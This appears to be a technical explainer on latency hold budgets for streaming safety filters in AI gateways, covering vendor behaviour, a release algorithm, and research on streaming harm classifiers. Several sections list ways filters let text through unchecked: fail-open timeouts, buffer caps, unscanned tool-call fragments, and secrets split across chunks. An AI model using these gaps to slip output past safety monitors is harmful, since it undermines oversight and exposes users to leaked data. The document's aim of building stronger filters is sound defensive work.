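# Latency Budgets for Held Output in Streaming Safety Filters

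## How streamed output is held and checked

A streaming safety filter is a program that checks a language model's answer while the model is still writing it and decides, one stretch at a time, what text to release to the user. Companies use these filters to keep material such as private data, abuse and copyrighted text out of their chatbots' answers. A filter that withholds text until a check finishes makes the user wait. A hold budget limits that wait by setting the longest time any piece of text may stay in the filter before the filter has to abandon the answer.

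### From the model to the screen

A language model writes one token at a time, each a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. By default, OpenAI's programming interface sends an answer only once it is complete, according to the company's *Streaming API responses*. Long answers then mean long waits, so OpenAI also offers streaming, which sends the beginning of an answer to an application while the model generates the rest.

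Many such streams travel as server-sent events, a simple web format. The application makes one ordinary HTTP request, and the server keeps the connection open and sends a series of small text messages, each on a line that begins with "data:". OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists the contents of a message in its Chat Completions interface, including an identifier that stays the same for the whole answer, a "delta" with the new text, and a "finish reason" that records why the model stopped. In a sample stream in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the answer to "What is color?" arrives in successive messages carrying "Color", "is" and "a".

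The upstream is the model provider or inference server that produces the stream, or the request sent to it. The client is the application that receives the stream, such as a chat window. The gateway sits between them, relaying the stream and running the safety rules. A rule is one safety check with its settings (vendors often say "guardrail" or "policy"). A decision is a rule's verdict on a stretch of text, such as pass or block.

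The gateway does not have to be a separate machine. OpenAI Guardrails, for instance, is a code library that developers use instead of the ordinary OpenAI client, so the checks run inside their own application. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, the filter runs alongside the model within the service.

The gateway can delay, change or discard a message only until it writes the message to the connection, because server-sent events have no command for taking back an earlier message. The gateway can send a later message that tells the client to delete the text, and a chat window will remove it from the screen if the client's code handles that instruction. By then, a person may have read the text, or a program may have copied it or acted on it.

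### One answer, three arrangements

Suppose a tenant asks a housing association's chatbot how to report a broken boiler. The model writes eight sentences, and the fifth gives a named engineer's private mobile number from a staff document. The gateway has a rule against private phone numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, the first token arrives immediately, the model takes one second to write each sentence, and each check takes half a second. For each check, the gateway collects a chunk of text, which here is two sentences.

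One option is to release text immediately and check it in parallel. The gateway passes each token to the tenant as it arrives and gives the rule a copy, so the tenant reads at the model's pace. The fifth sentence, which contains the phone number, is complete on the screen after five seconds. The gateway submits sentences five and six after six seconds and gets a verdict half a second later. By then, the phone number has been visible for a second and a half and the seventh sentence is half written. The gateway can stop the stream at that point, but the tenant still has six and a half sentences, including the phone number, unless the client has code to erase them.

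A more cautious gateway holds each chunk until its verdict arrives. Held output is text that the gateway has received from upstream but not yet released to the client. The tenant now sees nothing for two and a half seconds, then two sentences together, then two more at four and a half seconds. The block verdict still arrives at six and a half seconds, but the phone number never leaves the gateway. After the first four sentences, the tenant gets an error or a notice that the rest is unavailable. The tenant also loses the sixth sentence, which was harmless, because it shared a chunk with the fifth.

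The gateway can also hold the whole answer. It collects all eight sentences, checks them together and finishes after eight and a half seconds. If it blocks the answer, the tenant sees none of it, only a refusal or an error. This is the slowest arrangement, but it lets the gateway apply the rule to complete text. OpenAI warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate than finished ones. Holding the whole answer also prevents the tenant from seeing one that breaks off partway.

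The usual measure of the difference is time to first byte, the time between the client sending its request and receiving the first byte of answer text. Response headers and keepalives, the empty messages that stop a quiet connection from closing, do not count, because a gateway could send both immediately and still leave the screen blank. For a clean answer, time to first byte is close to zero when the gateway releases first, two and a half seconds when it holds in chunks, and eight and a half seconds when it holds everything. The last sentence arrives at eight and a half seconds under both kinds of holding, so the tenant gains only an earlier start from chunks.

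### OpenAI Guardrails and Azure OpenAI

OpenAI Guardrails offers the two extremes. In its default mode, which OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* also calls non-streaming, every rule finishes before the user sees any output. OpenAI recommends this mode for compliance-critical work. If a rule finds a violation, the library by default raises an exception, an error that the application's own code has to catch, according to OpenAI's notes on these "tripwires". In the boiler example, the developer would therefore choose what the tenant reads instead.

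The other mode needs only the setting "stream=True". Rules on the user's input run first, then the answer goes to the user immediately while the output rules run in parallel. OpenAI reserves this mode for low-risk applications where speed matters, and warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a rule triggers. However, the phone number stays visible unless the application removes it.

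By default, Azure OpenAI holds and checks every streamed answer in parts. Microsoft's *Content streaming* says the service buffers part of the answer, runs the filter on it, and either returns the text or blocks it and returns an error. It repeats this until the stream ends. The user therefore receives the answer in chunks the size of the buffer, but Microsoft gives neither that size nor a limit on how long text may stay in the buffer. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting note for a toolkit that many web applications use, describes streaming on Azure as slow and "in big chunks". It passes on a fix from users, who suggest switching to Microsoft's other mode.

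The other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, releases tokens one by one without buffering and sends the filter's findings afterward in separate messages called annotations. In late 2024 it was a preview for customers with special approval, but Microsoft now lists it as generally available to all customers. The company suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

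With the Asynchronous Filter, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, and the stream stops after the signal. This limit applies to text rather than time, and it is loose for short answers. If the boiler answer's eight sentences average 90 characters each, the whole answer is 720 characters long, so the signal could come after the last word and still be within the guarantee.

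In one of Microsoft's sample streams, the user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song, and the words go out one at a time. An annotation then clears a stretch of 991 characters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message covers the same stretch, reports protected text and ends the stream with the finish reason "content_filter". By then the client has already received the lyrics, and it would have been wrong to treat the first annotation as full clearance. In the other sample, the harmless answer about color, the message announcing that the model has stopped comes before the final annotation, so the filter is still checking after the text ends. Microsoft advises developers to follow the "check_offset" field, which marks how far the text has been fully checked, and to build redaction into the client.

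Azure, too, holds the whole response when the application does not request streaming. According to Microsoft, if the filter flags the response, the call returns no content, except in rare cases when it returns part of a longer response.

Other vendors offer similar choices under different names. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. The default "synchronous" mode buffers and scans chunks before release, and the alternative is "asynchronous". The gateway company Portkey documents an extreme form of releasing first. Its gateway forwards the entire answer, marks the end of the stream, and only then runs its output rules and sends the verdict in one additional message. The tenant would have all eight sentences before the gateway had checked the fifth. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, does not apply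 its output rules to streamed answers. Anyone using a gateway's output rules should therefore test them with streaming on, because the same rule may block a complete answer and let a streamed one through.

### When a check does not finish

In the boiler example, every check came back in half a second. Real checks can be faster, and Microsoft says its own add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point in a request where they run. But a rule may depend on another server or a second language model, and either can be overloaded or down. If the verdict on sentences five and six never comes, the tenant is left with four sentences and an open connection if the gateway holds output in chunks, or a blank screen if it holds the whole answer. Both look like a slow model to the tenant, and neither design includes a way to end the wait.

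OpenAI holds some streams on its own servers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when a user may be violating the company's policies, it may delay a streamed response while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins if the response passes; otherwise, the request stops and no tokens appear. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that such a check can make a response take longer than usual. The company advises developers to consider a loading spinner for delayed streams, which makes a wait of a few seconds easier to bear but doesn't help if the wait never ends.

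A hold budget caps how long the oldest text still in the gateway may wait. The gateway also needs a rule for what to do with unchecked text when time runs out. It can fail open, which means releasing text when a check cannot finish, or fail closed, which means withholding it.

Products outside the field of language models face the same choice, and some fail open while others fail closed. Administrators of Google's Chrome browser can set a deadline for scans that look for malware or leaking company data. If a scan overruns, the service fails open and signals the browser to allow the content, according to Google's *Set up timeout deadlines for DLP & malware scans*. The content filter in the web proxy from network equipment maker LANCOM Systems has a default limit of 3,000 milliseconds. If the filter takes longer, it fails closed and the user gets an error page. Administrators can also set LANCOM's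 limit to zero, which makes the wait unlimited.

Model vendors do not always make it obvious whether their filters fail open or closed. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft says the request "will still complete without content filtering", and the only trace is an error message inside the response that the application has to look for. Microsoft's example is a non-streaming call, and Microsoft does not state the time limit. OpenAI Guardrails also fails open by default when a rule cannot run, for example because its settings name a model that does not exist. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this default "Fail-Safe", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean the opposite. The library's fail-closed setting, which raises an exception, is called "Fail-Secure".

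Failing closed takes more work in a stream than in a web proxy, because part of the answer may already be on the screen when the time limit expires. The gateway has to discard the held output, end the stream with an error that the client can recognize, and cancel the upstream request so that the model stops generating.

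## Defining the hold budget and enforcing it

Hold age is the time since the oldest byte still in the gateway arrived there. To write this as a formula, number the bytes of an answer from 1 upward and let a(i) be the time when byte i reached the gateway. If the gateway has released the first r bytes by time t and holds at least one more, then:

hold age at time t = t − a(r + 1)

When the gateway holds nothing, the hold age is zero. With a hold budget of B, the gateway must release byte r + 1 within B of its arrival or end the stream. Because bytes leave in the order they arrive, no held byte is older than byte r + 1, so the limit covers them all.

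In the boiler example, with chunks of two sentences, the hold age reaches two and a half seconds before the first release. It then falls to half a second rather than zero, because the third sentence began to arrive while the gateway was checking the first two. A two-second budget would cut off even a clean answer, while a three-second budget would leave half a second to spare.

The clock starts when a byte arrives, even if the gateway cannot check it yet. An upstream sometimes splits one server-sent event across several network packets, and the gateway must wait for the rest before it can read the text. The language model proxy library onwards collects the fragments until it finds the blank line that ends an event, with a cap of 64 KB per stream. A gateway that started timing only at the blank line would not count this wait, and if the rest of the event never came, it would never start timing.

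### Why other limits do not bound hold age

Gateways have other limits that can be mistaken for a hold budget. Two failures show the difference. In one, the upstream stops sending output when a chunk is half full. In the other, the upstream keeps sending it, but the verdict on an earlier chunk never arrives.

| Limit | Upstream goes silent mid-chunk | Verdict never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Check timeout | Never fires, because no check has started | Fires, but ignores the time the chunk took to fill |
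| Buffer cap | Never fires, because the buffer has stopped growing | Fires when the buffer is full |
| Idle timeout | Fires after a set period of silence | Never fires while text keeps arriving |
| Total stream limit | Fires at a set time after the stream began | Fires at a set time after the stream began |
| Hold budget | Fires when the oldest held byte reaches age B | Fires when the oldest held byte reaches age B |

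A check timeout covers only the last part of the wait, after the chunk has filled. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token chunk takes about four seconds to fill. If the check then takes 50 milliseconds, the first token has waited just over four seconds, but a 100-millisecond check timeout would not trigger. If the model slows to 10 tokens per second, the wait grows to about 20 seconds under the same settings. Sample configurations for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit use chunks of 50 and 300 tokens, which take one and six seconds to fill at 50 tokens per second. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* also uses 50 tokens in its example, and notes that larger buffers reduce the number of calls to the checking service but may delay enforcement.

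The gap between the timeout and the actual delay is widest when a gateway holds the whole answer. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to connect AISIX, its AI gateway, to Amazon's checking service. The sample configuration allows 2,000 milliseconds for a verdict, and a "serial" setting removes the timeout. When the service masks private data, AISIX holds the streamed answer, scans it once and then releases it. An answer that takes 40 seconds to write can therefore wait almost 42 seconds without breaching the timeout.

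Checks can also queue. According to its *External Processing Filter (proto)* documentation, the Envoy proxy applies the timeout for an external check to each message separately and resets the timer whenever it sends a message that needs a response. Text waiting behind two slow checks can therefore be held for most of both timeouts before its own begins.

The time a byte cap takes to fill depends on what the gateway counts and how fast the model writes. AISIX's default cap is 262,144 bytes. At four bytes of English text per token, a model writing 50 tokens per second would take about 22 minutes to fill it. If the cap counts whole events, at about 150 bytes each, the buffer fills in about 35 seconds. A cap is still necessary to protect memory, since a thousand full buffers of this size take up about 260 MB. A filter can also leak text once it reaches its cap. TYPO3's *ADR-088*, a design record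 from the web publishing system, describes an earlier redaction filter that passed text through unchecked after 50 KB and leaked a secret beyond that point. The developers removed the passthrough.

An idle timeout measures the time since a stream's last activity. In MuleSoft's *Stream Idle Timeout Policy*, activity in either direction restarts the clock, and the default limit is 300 seconds. If a check hangs while the model is still writing, each new token restarts the clock, so the timeout won't trigger while tokens keep arriving, even as the held text gets older.

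A total stream limit bounds hold age, since no text can wait longer than the stream lasts, but it also cuts off answers that are streaming normally. A three-second limit would end the boiler answer before the model had written half of it, no matter how quickly the gateway checked the text. The limit is better suited to a gateway that holds the whole answer, because the first byte already has to wait for the entire stream. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has such a limit. Its test sets the limit to 500 milliseconds and uses a fake upstream that sends a token every 10 milliseconds and never signals the end of its answer. The test passes if the stream stops within five seconds. Because this upstream never goes silent, the test doesn't check whether the limit works when no text is arriving.

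Two products have time settings that resemble a hold budget but don't enforce one. OxideShield's *Streaming Protection* lists a maximum of 2,000 milliseconds between checks, which determines when a check starts but not when its verdict has to arrive. In the sample code, text that arrives between checks goes straight to the client. API7's *AI Aliyun Content Moderation* describes an APISIX plugin that can check text in batches, after 128 bytes or three seconds. API7's *AI Aliyun Content Moderation Configuration* explains that the plugin applies the three-second limit only when it processes a new piece of the response, "not by an independent timer". If the model stalls after 100 bytes, the three seconds can therefore pass without a check. The plugin also waits up to 10,000 milliseconds for the moderation service, then lets the text continue.

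### The release algorithm

A gateway can enforce a hold budget with three positions in the stream and one timer. The received position is the number of bytes that have arrived, the cleared position is the number that have passed the rules, and the released position is the number the gateway has sent. The released position can never exceed the cleared position, which can never exceed the received position.

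```
received = cleared = released = 0
deadline = none
ended = false        # once true, ignore every event

when bytes arrive:
    record their arrival time
    received += number of bytes
    if deadline is none: deadline = now + B
    start a check if a chunk is ready

when a verdict arrives:
    if now > deadline or verdict is block: stop
    else:
        cleared = end of the unbroken run of passed text
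        release up to cleared

when the deadline passes:
    stop

when upstream ends:
    check any text not yet submitted
    close normally once released = received

after each release:
    released = position of the last byte sent
    if released = received: deadline = none
    else: deadline = arrival(released + 1) + B

stop:
    ended = true
    discard held output
    end the stream with an error
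    cancel the upstream request
```

The timer starts when bytes arrive at a gateway that is holding no text. Bytes that arrive while text is already held need their own arrival time but do not change the deadline. If they postponed it, the hold budget would become an idle timeout. All the bytes from one network read can share a timestamp, so the gateway does not need to store one for each byte.

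A pass verdict advances the cleared position only as far as the text has passed without a gap. If the verdict on the third chunk arrives before the verdict on the second, the cleared position stays where it is until the second chunk passes. When several rules check the same text, the cleared position is the point that all of them have passed. The gateway should also release whole events, since the client can't use part of one. If the gateway rewrites the text and splits it again, it must not split a multi-byte character. TYPO3's filter avoids this by moving the cut back to the start of the character.

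After a partial release, the deadline moves to the arrival time of the oldest byte still held plus B. In the boiler example with a three-second budget, the first deadline is at three seconds. The gateway releases sentences one and two at two and a half seconds. Sentence three began to arrive at two seconds, so the new deadline is at five seconds. The next release, at four and a half seconds, moves the deadline to seven seconds. Restarting the timer at each release would instead give sentence three until five and a half seconds. Text at the back of a long queue could then wait many times longer than the budget, because the timer would restart whenever the gateway released something ahead of it.

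If the verdict on sentences five and six has not arrived by the seven-second mark, the gateway stops, and the tenant also loses any part of sentence seven that has arrived.

The timer keeps running after the upstream response ends, because the filter may not yet have returned a verdict on the last text. If the gateway is holding no text when the response ends, it closes the stream normally.

### Difficult cases

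The gateway may receive a pass verdict just before the deadline but handle it just after. Suppose the deadline is at 7.000 seconds and a verdict arrives at 6.999, but the gateway is busy and does not handle it until 7.004. The gateway has to discard the text because it has waited too long, even though the check finished in time. The code that handles verdicts therefore compares the clock with the deadline instead of assuming that the timer would already have fired, so that the result is the same whichever event the program receives first.

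The gateway also has to handle events one at a time. Otherwise, one thread could check that time remains and prepare to send the text while another thread fires the timer and sends the error. The client would then receive the text after the error. A lock around both the comparison and the write prevents this, and the "ended" flag makes the first outcome final. The gateway should use a clock that only moves forward, because a correction to the ordinary system clock could lengthen or shorten the wait. Timers can still fire a few milliseconds late on a busy machine, so an operator who needs a strict limit should set the timer slightly short of B.

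If a client stops reading, an ordinary write can block while holding the lock, and the timer, which needs the same lock, cannot fire. The gateway therefore needs writes that return immediately and report how much text the connection accepted, and the released position should advance only by that amount. Text that has passed its checks but that the connection has not accepted stays in the gateway and continues to age, so by the definition above the stream ends when that text's age reaches B. Since this text is already safe to send, an operator may want to give a phone on a poor connection more time, which requires a separate, longer limit for cleared text. If the cleared position is ahead of the released position when the timer fires, the client caused the delay.

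The gateway should also keep reading from the upstream while it waits for a verdict. If it pauses, new text collects in the operating system's network buffer, where it has no arrival time and so does not count toward the hold age. The buffer cap should limit how much text accumulates.

When the upstream stalls halfway through a chunk, the gateway can submit the partial chunk while enough time remains for a verdict, instead of waiting for the deadline. A time trigger like OxideShield's is well suited to this. With a three-second budget and checks that take half a second, the gateway must submit the text within two and a half seconds of the oldest byte's arrival. If the text passes, the gateway releases it and the hold age returns to zero. An idle timeout can then handle the silent upstream. Early submission only works for rules that can judge an incomplete chunk.

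The last chunk of an answer is usually incomplete, so the gateway should check it as soon as the upstream ends, without extending the deadline. The gateway must send the messages that announce the end of the answer after the text, or the client may close the connection before the last words arrive. If the upstream connection breaks partway through an event, the gateway should discard the fragment because the rest will never arrive.

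Tool calls take longer to check than ordinary text. A tool call is the model's request for the client to run something, such as a program that reads a file, and it arrives in fragments. In an example from LangWatch's *Streaming*, one fragment contains `{"path":` and the next contains `"./README.md"}`. A rule needs the complete call to judge it, but the client may act as soon as the last fragment arrives. Kong's *Straiker Coding Agent Streaming* warns that the plugin cannot hold the response, so it cannot stop a tool call before the client runs it. Kong recommends the buffered version for unattended agents. LangWatch's gateway skips its streaming check for tool-call fragments.

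A fail-closed gateway has to hold the first fragment of a tool call until the complete call has passed the filter, and the hold clock runs the whole time. At 50 tokens per second, a call that writes a 2,000-token file takes 40 seconds to arrive, so with a budget of a few seconds the gateway would always reject it. The operator has to either choose a larger budget B for streams that can contain tool calls or accept that the gateway will reject long calls.

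No rule can pass an unreadable event, so the cleared position cannot move beyond it, and waiting for the deadline gains nothing. The gateway can either end the stream immediately or remove the event and continue. Pipelock, a security proxy, ends the stream if an event contains invalid UTF-8 or exceeds 64 KiB, according to its *SSE Streaming and Inline Response Scanning*. It rejects compressed streams before forwarding any bytes. It also drops comment lines, which upstreams use as keepalives, so that nobody can smuggle text through them.

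### AISIX and DefenseClaw

According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX either holds the full answer or releases it in checked windows, depending on the type of rule. It does not hold output for rules in monitor mode, which only record what they would have done. By default, AISIX blocks an answer that exceeds the buffer cap. Lin (2026) writes in *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* that the default cap size is a starting point, not a universal setting. For some types of rule, operators can choose to fail open at the cap instead of blocking. AISIX then releases the buffered text unchecked and skips the check at the end of the stream. It does not record this as a bypass, so an operator who relies on the bypass records would miss it.

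On two of its routes, AISIX examines held streams event by event. It removes a complete event if the content is not valid JSON, but still checks the removed text against blocking rules. It also drops an unreadable event at the end of a broken stream. If nothing readable remains, it refuses the response, even if the operator has chosen to fail open. On the route for Anthropic's message format, it also refuses a held stream if more than 1 MiB accumulates before an event ends. However, an event of an unfamiliar type goes to the client unscanned if it is valid JSON. API7 accepts this gap because rejecting such events would break correct responses.

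DefenseClaw, a gateway from Cisco, mainly holds the beginning of an answer. In action mode, which enforces its rules, it buffers the first 1,024 bytes of text, or the whole answer if it is shorter, before checking and releasing anything. Filling this buffer takes about five seconds at 50 tokens per second and four bytes per token. DefenseClaw then scans the text each time it grows by at least 500 characters. Cisco describes holding ordinary text only for the first buffer, so later text can apparently reach the client before the scan that covers it. These scans look for fixed patterns because a second language model would be too slow to judge every chunk. DefenseClaw runs the full inspection only when the answer is complete. Cisco's *Events and streaming* says the gateway can cancel a stream after a high-severity finding in text or a tool call.

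DefenseClaw is stricter with tool calls, holding their fragments until the stream ends and it has inspected them, so a call near the start of a long answer waits for all the text that follows. DefenseClaw also caps the first buffer at 1 MiB for streams in a provider's own format. The cap appears to cover streams with little readable text, since ordinary text would reach the 1,024-byte threshold first. DefenseClaw makes its first release when the buffer reaches the cap, whereas AISIX blocks the answer at its own cap by default.

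### Time limits on held text

No vendor appears to document a limit on how long text is held that fails closed. AISIX and DefenseClaw limit how much text they hold, but under their documented settings, that text could wait indefinitely if the upstream stalls. AWS says Bedrock's synchronous mode holds text until the scan completes. Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* proposes using start and stop patterns in the text to control buffering, so a missing stop pattern could keep text waiting until the stream ends.

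Akka's *How do you apply a guardrail to a response* describes behavior closer to what a hold budget requires. Akka's software groups tokens into units and releases each unit only after it passes. If a required check fails or times out, the software withholds the text. But this timeout applies to the check, and Akka gives no limit on how long a unit may take to fill. LangWatch's timeout also applies to the check, allowing only 50 milliseconds per chunk, but its gateway fails open. LangWatch argues that blocking a user's stream because of a slow policy service is worse than letting some text through unchecked.

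The closest match to a hold budget is the "max_hold_ms" setting in Bauxite, a proxy that removes private data from answers. Bauxite's *Streaming Redaction* gives a sample value of 50 milliseconds. When the latest text looks like the beginning of an email address, such as "john.doe@", Bauxite holds it until the next piece of text confirms or rules out a match. If the time runs out first, Bauxite fails open and releases the text. The limit applies only to partial matches, not to text that Bauxite keeps in memory for a slow client. At 50 tokens per second, tokens arrive 20 milliseconds apart, so if the model pauses for three tokens, or 60 milliseconds, the first half of the address can reach the client despite Bauxite's "No-Leak" guarantee.

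## How much text a check needs

A short hold budget limits how much new text a check can examine. If a check takes half a second and the budget is one second, the gateway has half a second to collect new text. That is about 25 tokens from a model that writes 50 per second, or five from one that writes 10. The gateway can keep a copy of the text it has already released and give it to the rule as context, but it cannot supply the words that come next, and under some rules the verdict depends on those words.

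### Secrets split across chunks

Exact patterns are the easiest case, because an operator often knows in advance how long a match can be. Suppose a rule looks for an 11-digit British mobile number without spaces, and the model writes "07700900123". If one chunk ends in "0770090" and the next begins with "0123", neither contains 11 digits, so a gateway that checks each chunk separately passes both and the tenant gets the whole number. A gateway that joins the chunks finds the match, but by then the first seven digits are on the screen.

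To prevent this, the gateway checks all the text so far and releases everything except the last L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest possible match. An unfinished match is never longer than L − 1 characters, so none of it is released. In this example, the gateway holds back 10 characters, so the first seven digits stay there until the other four arrive. Bauxite holds back less text, because it holds the latest text only when that text could be the start of a match.

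TYPO3's filter, which masks secrets such as access keys, always holds back the last 128 bytes. At four bytes per token, this delays text by about 0.64 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 3.2 seconds at 10 tokens per second, even if the check takes no time. A half-second hold budget would therefore end almost every answer because of the settings rather than a slow check.

The filter must also keep the original text. In TYPO3's example, a key arrives as "sk-abcdef012" and then "3456789". If the filter masked the first piece as "sk-\*\*\*" and added the second piece to the result, the asterisks would stop the text from matching the key pattern, and the remaining digits would leak. So the filter masks the original text again whenever a chunk arrives.

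Keeping all that text takes memory, so the earlier version stopped masking after 50 KB. The July 2026 version instead keeps a sliding window of recent text. It drops older text only at a point where masking the two sides separately gives the same result as masking them together, so the cut cannot fall inside a secret. If one unbroken match exceeds 1 MB, the filter deletes the middle of it rather than releasing it. Part of a credential can still leak if the label that identifies it is longer than the 128-byte tail.

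The held-back tail helps only with masking. A rule that rejects the entire answer cannot work this way, because most of the answer has already been sent by the time the rule triggers. TYPO3 requires the non-streaming route for a hard block.

No fixed tail is long enough for patterns with no maximum length, such as one word followed by another anywhere later on the same line. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that records how far each pattern has progressed, so it can recognize a match across any number of chunks without storing the text. In 101,653 test cases that cut text at different places, it always made the same decision as a filter that rescanned the whole answer. But it withholds only the chunk that completes the pattern, so the tenant in the phone number example would still receive the first seven digits. That may be acceptable for a forbidden phrase,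 but not for a password.

A pattern can also match too soon. A rule against the whole word "cat" matches when the text so far ends in "cat", even though the next letter may be an "s". Frost's filter checks only the text that has arrived. Waiting for one more token would avoid the mistake and add about 20 milliseconds of delay at 50 tokens per second.

Exact patterns miss anything the model writes another way, such as a phone number spelled out in words. Catching harm that depends on meaning takes a classifier, a model trained to score text as harmful or harmless. It is much harder to say how much text a classifier needs.

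### Classifiers and unfinished answers

Most safety classifiers learn from complete answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested such a classifier on incomplete ones. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on complete answers, then reran it on each partial answer after every new token. The model correctly passed 93.29% of harmless answers when it judged them complete, but only 63.18% when it judged them token by token, so it would have cut off more than a third of them.

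A filter that judges text too early can block a harmless answer. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of "how to overdose", which a filter may block at the last word even in advice on preventing overdoses. They tested several filters on four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. One was Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Its smallest version led to wrongful refusals in 28.37% of cases on average, and its eight-billion-parameter version in 11.41%. Predicting the rest of the answer can partly make up for the missing text. When Wang and colleagues added a second step to the smallest version that makes this prediction before confirming an alarm, the rate fell to 7.20%.

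Li and colleagues trained a classifier on unfinished text from the start. Their "streaming content monitor" scores every token and ends the answer once it has counted a set number of harmful ones. They trained it on FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on each word. The largest version passed 97.72% of harmless answers and caught 97.19% of harmful ones. All three sizes scored above 95% on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. These scores are close to those of classifiers that check complete answers, but the monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average.

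The amount of text the monitor needs varies widely around the average. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. In a 400-token answer, 30% is 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds of text at 50 tokens per second. A gateway that held that much would still have begun to release up to a fifth of the harmful answers before the monitor flagged them. The operator can also change how many harmful tokens are needed to stop an answer. As Li and colleagues raised this number, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

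Later work cast doubt on the data behind the 18% figure. FineHarm uses a language model to mark harmful sentences, then labels every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, reports that a manual inspection found many errors in these labels. It also reports that most unsafe answers in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the beginning, so a classifier can score well by reacting to a suspicious question without recognizing where the answer becomes harmful.

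Ant built a harder test, SingStreamBench, whose core is 210 hand-checked examples. Many of the unsafe answers in it open with safe text, and other answers are safe throughout. Ant measured how reliably each classifier scored harmful tokens above safe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, scored 0.955 on FineHarm but 0.868 on the new test. Ant's classifier, SingProbe, scored about 0.96 on both. Ant did not test Li's monitor, so nobody knows how far its 18% would rise on answers that begin safely.

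Researchers have also moved away from word-by-word labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a streaming filter that needs no such labels. SingProbe learns from labels on whole answers and reads the internal states of the model that is writing, as do the filters in *ADTGuard* (2026) and *PGuard* (2026). Checking these states takes very little computation, but a gateway in front of another company's model usually has no access to them. The states also don't contain the words the model has yet to write.

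### SentGuard and the first few sentences

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check output one sentence at a time, arguing that a token carries too little meaning and a complete answer arrives too late. Their filter holds each sentence in a buffer, checks it together with everything before it, and releases it if it passes. The check averages 36 milliseconds and usually finishes while the model is writing the next sentence. The "sentences" average only about 10 tokens because they end at commas as well as full stops. The filter does not treat code differently, so a long stretch of code without punctuation would become one chunk.

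Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations, to train and test the filter. The table shows the share of unsafe StreamSafe answers that each classifier flagged within a given number of sentences. The last column is calculated from the average sentence length.

| Sentences seen | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | Time to write them at 50 tokens per second |
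|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.55% | 25.73% | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 89.75% | 36.94% | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 96.32% | 76.21% | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 99.81% | 90.91% | 1.2 seconds |

SentGuard had an advantage here because it had trained on other conversations from the same collection. But on WildGuardTest, a benchmark from another group, it still flagged 88.73% of unsafe answers by the second sentence, while the best rival flagged 71.48%. Much of this early detection comes from training on partial answers. A version trained only on complete answers flagged 66.92% of unsafe StreamSafe answers by the second sentence, compared with SentGuard's 89.75%.

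Across five benchmarks, SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers, ranging from 4.49% on WildGuardTest to 15.20% on Safe-RLHF. This count is strict because one false alarm at any sentence flags the whole answer. SentGuard can also return "uncertain", which these tests treated as unsafe. An operator who let uncertain text through would get fewer false alarms but catch less harmful text.

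If SentGuard flags an answer at the second sentence, it has already passed the first, and the user may be reading it. Based on the StreamSafe figures, a gateway that releases each sentence as soon as it passes would stop about 55 in 100 unsafe answers before the user sees anything. The user would see one sentence of another 35, two or three sentences of about seven more, and at least four sentences of the rest.

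The sentences shown before detection may or may not be harmful, because the benchmark counts from the start of the answer, not the start of the harm. When SentGuard flags an answer at its fourth sentence, the user has seen nothing harmful if the harm began there, but has seen three harmful sentences if it began in the first. The benchmark counts both cases as detection by sentence four.

A longer hold budget can recover some of this. If the gateway holds the first sentence until the second has passed, it stops about 90% of the unsafe answers before showing anything, and it needs roughly 0.4 seconds of text plus the time for a check. Waiting for four sentences raises the share to 96% and doubles the amount of text. The next two sentences add only about 3.5 percentage points. These times assume sentences of average length and a model that generates text at a steady speed, so a budget set exactly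 to them would cut off many ordinary answers.

### Forecasting harm

A filter can also act before the harmful text exists. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. Four language models each wrote four continuations of every unfinished answer in the training data. Another safety classifier scored all 16, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. An opening that promises instructions for building a bomb scores high before the first instruction appears, while an opening such as "The" scores low even if the answer it came from later became harmful.

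The researchers tested the timing on 813 harmful answers in which the benchmark marks the sentence where the harm begins. StreamGuard's largest version flagged 92.6% of them on time and missed 4.9% entirely, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in its strict setting flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. On harmless answers with dangerous-sounding words, their false alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6%, respectively.

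"On time" here means by the end of the harmful sentence, which is early enough for a gateway that holds complete sentences. If a gateway instead releases each token once it passes, the user could already have read most of the sentence. In 91% of the examples the marked sentence is the first one, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful halfway through.

Earlier alarms came with more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful continuation lowered false alarms to 4.1%, but StreamGuard was on time in only 82.5% of cases.

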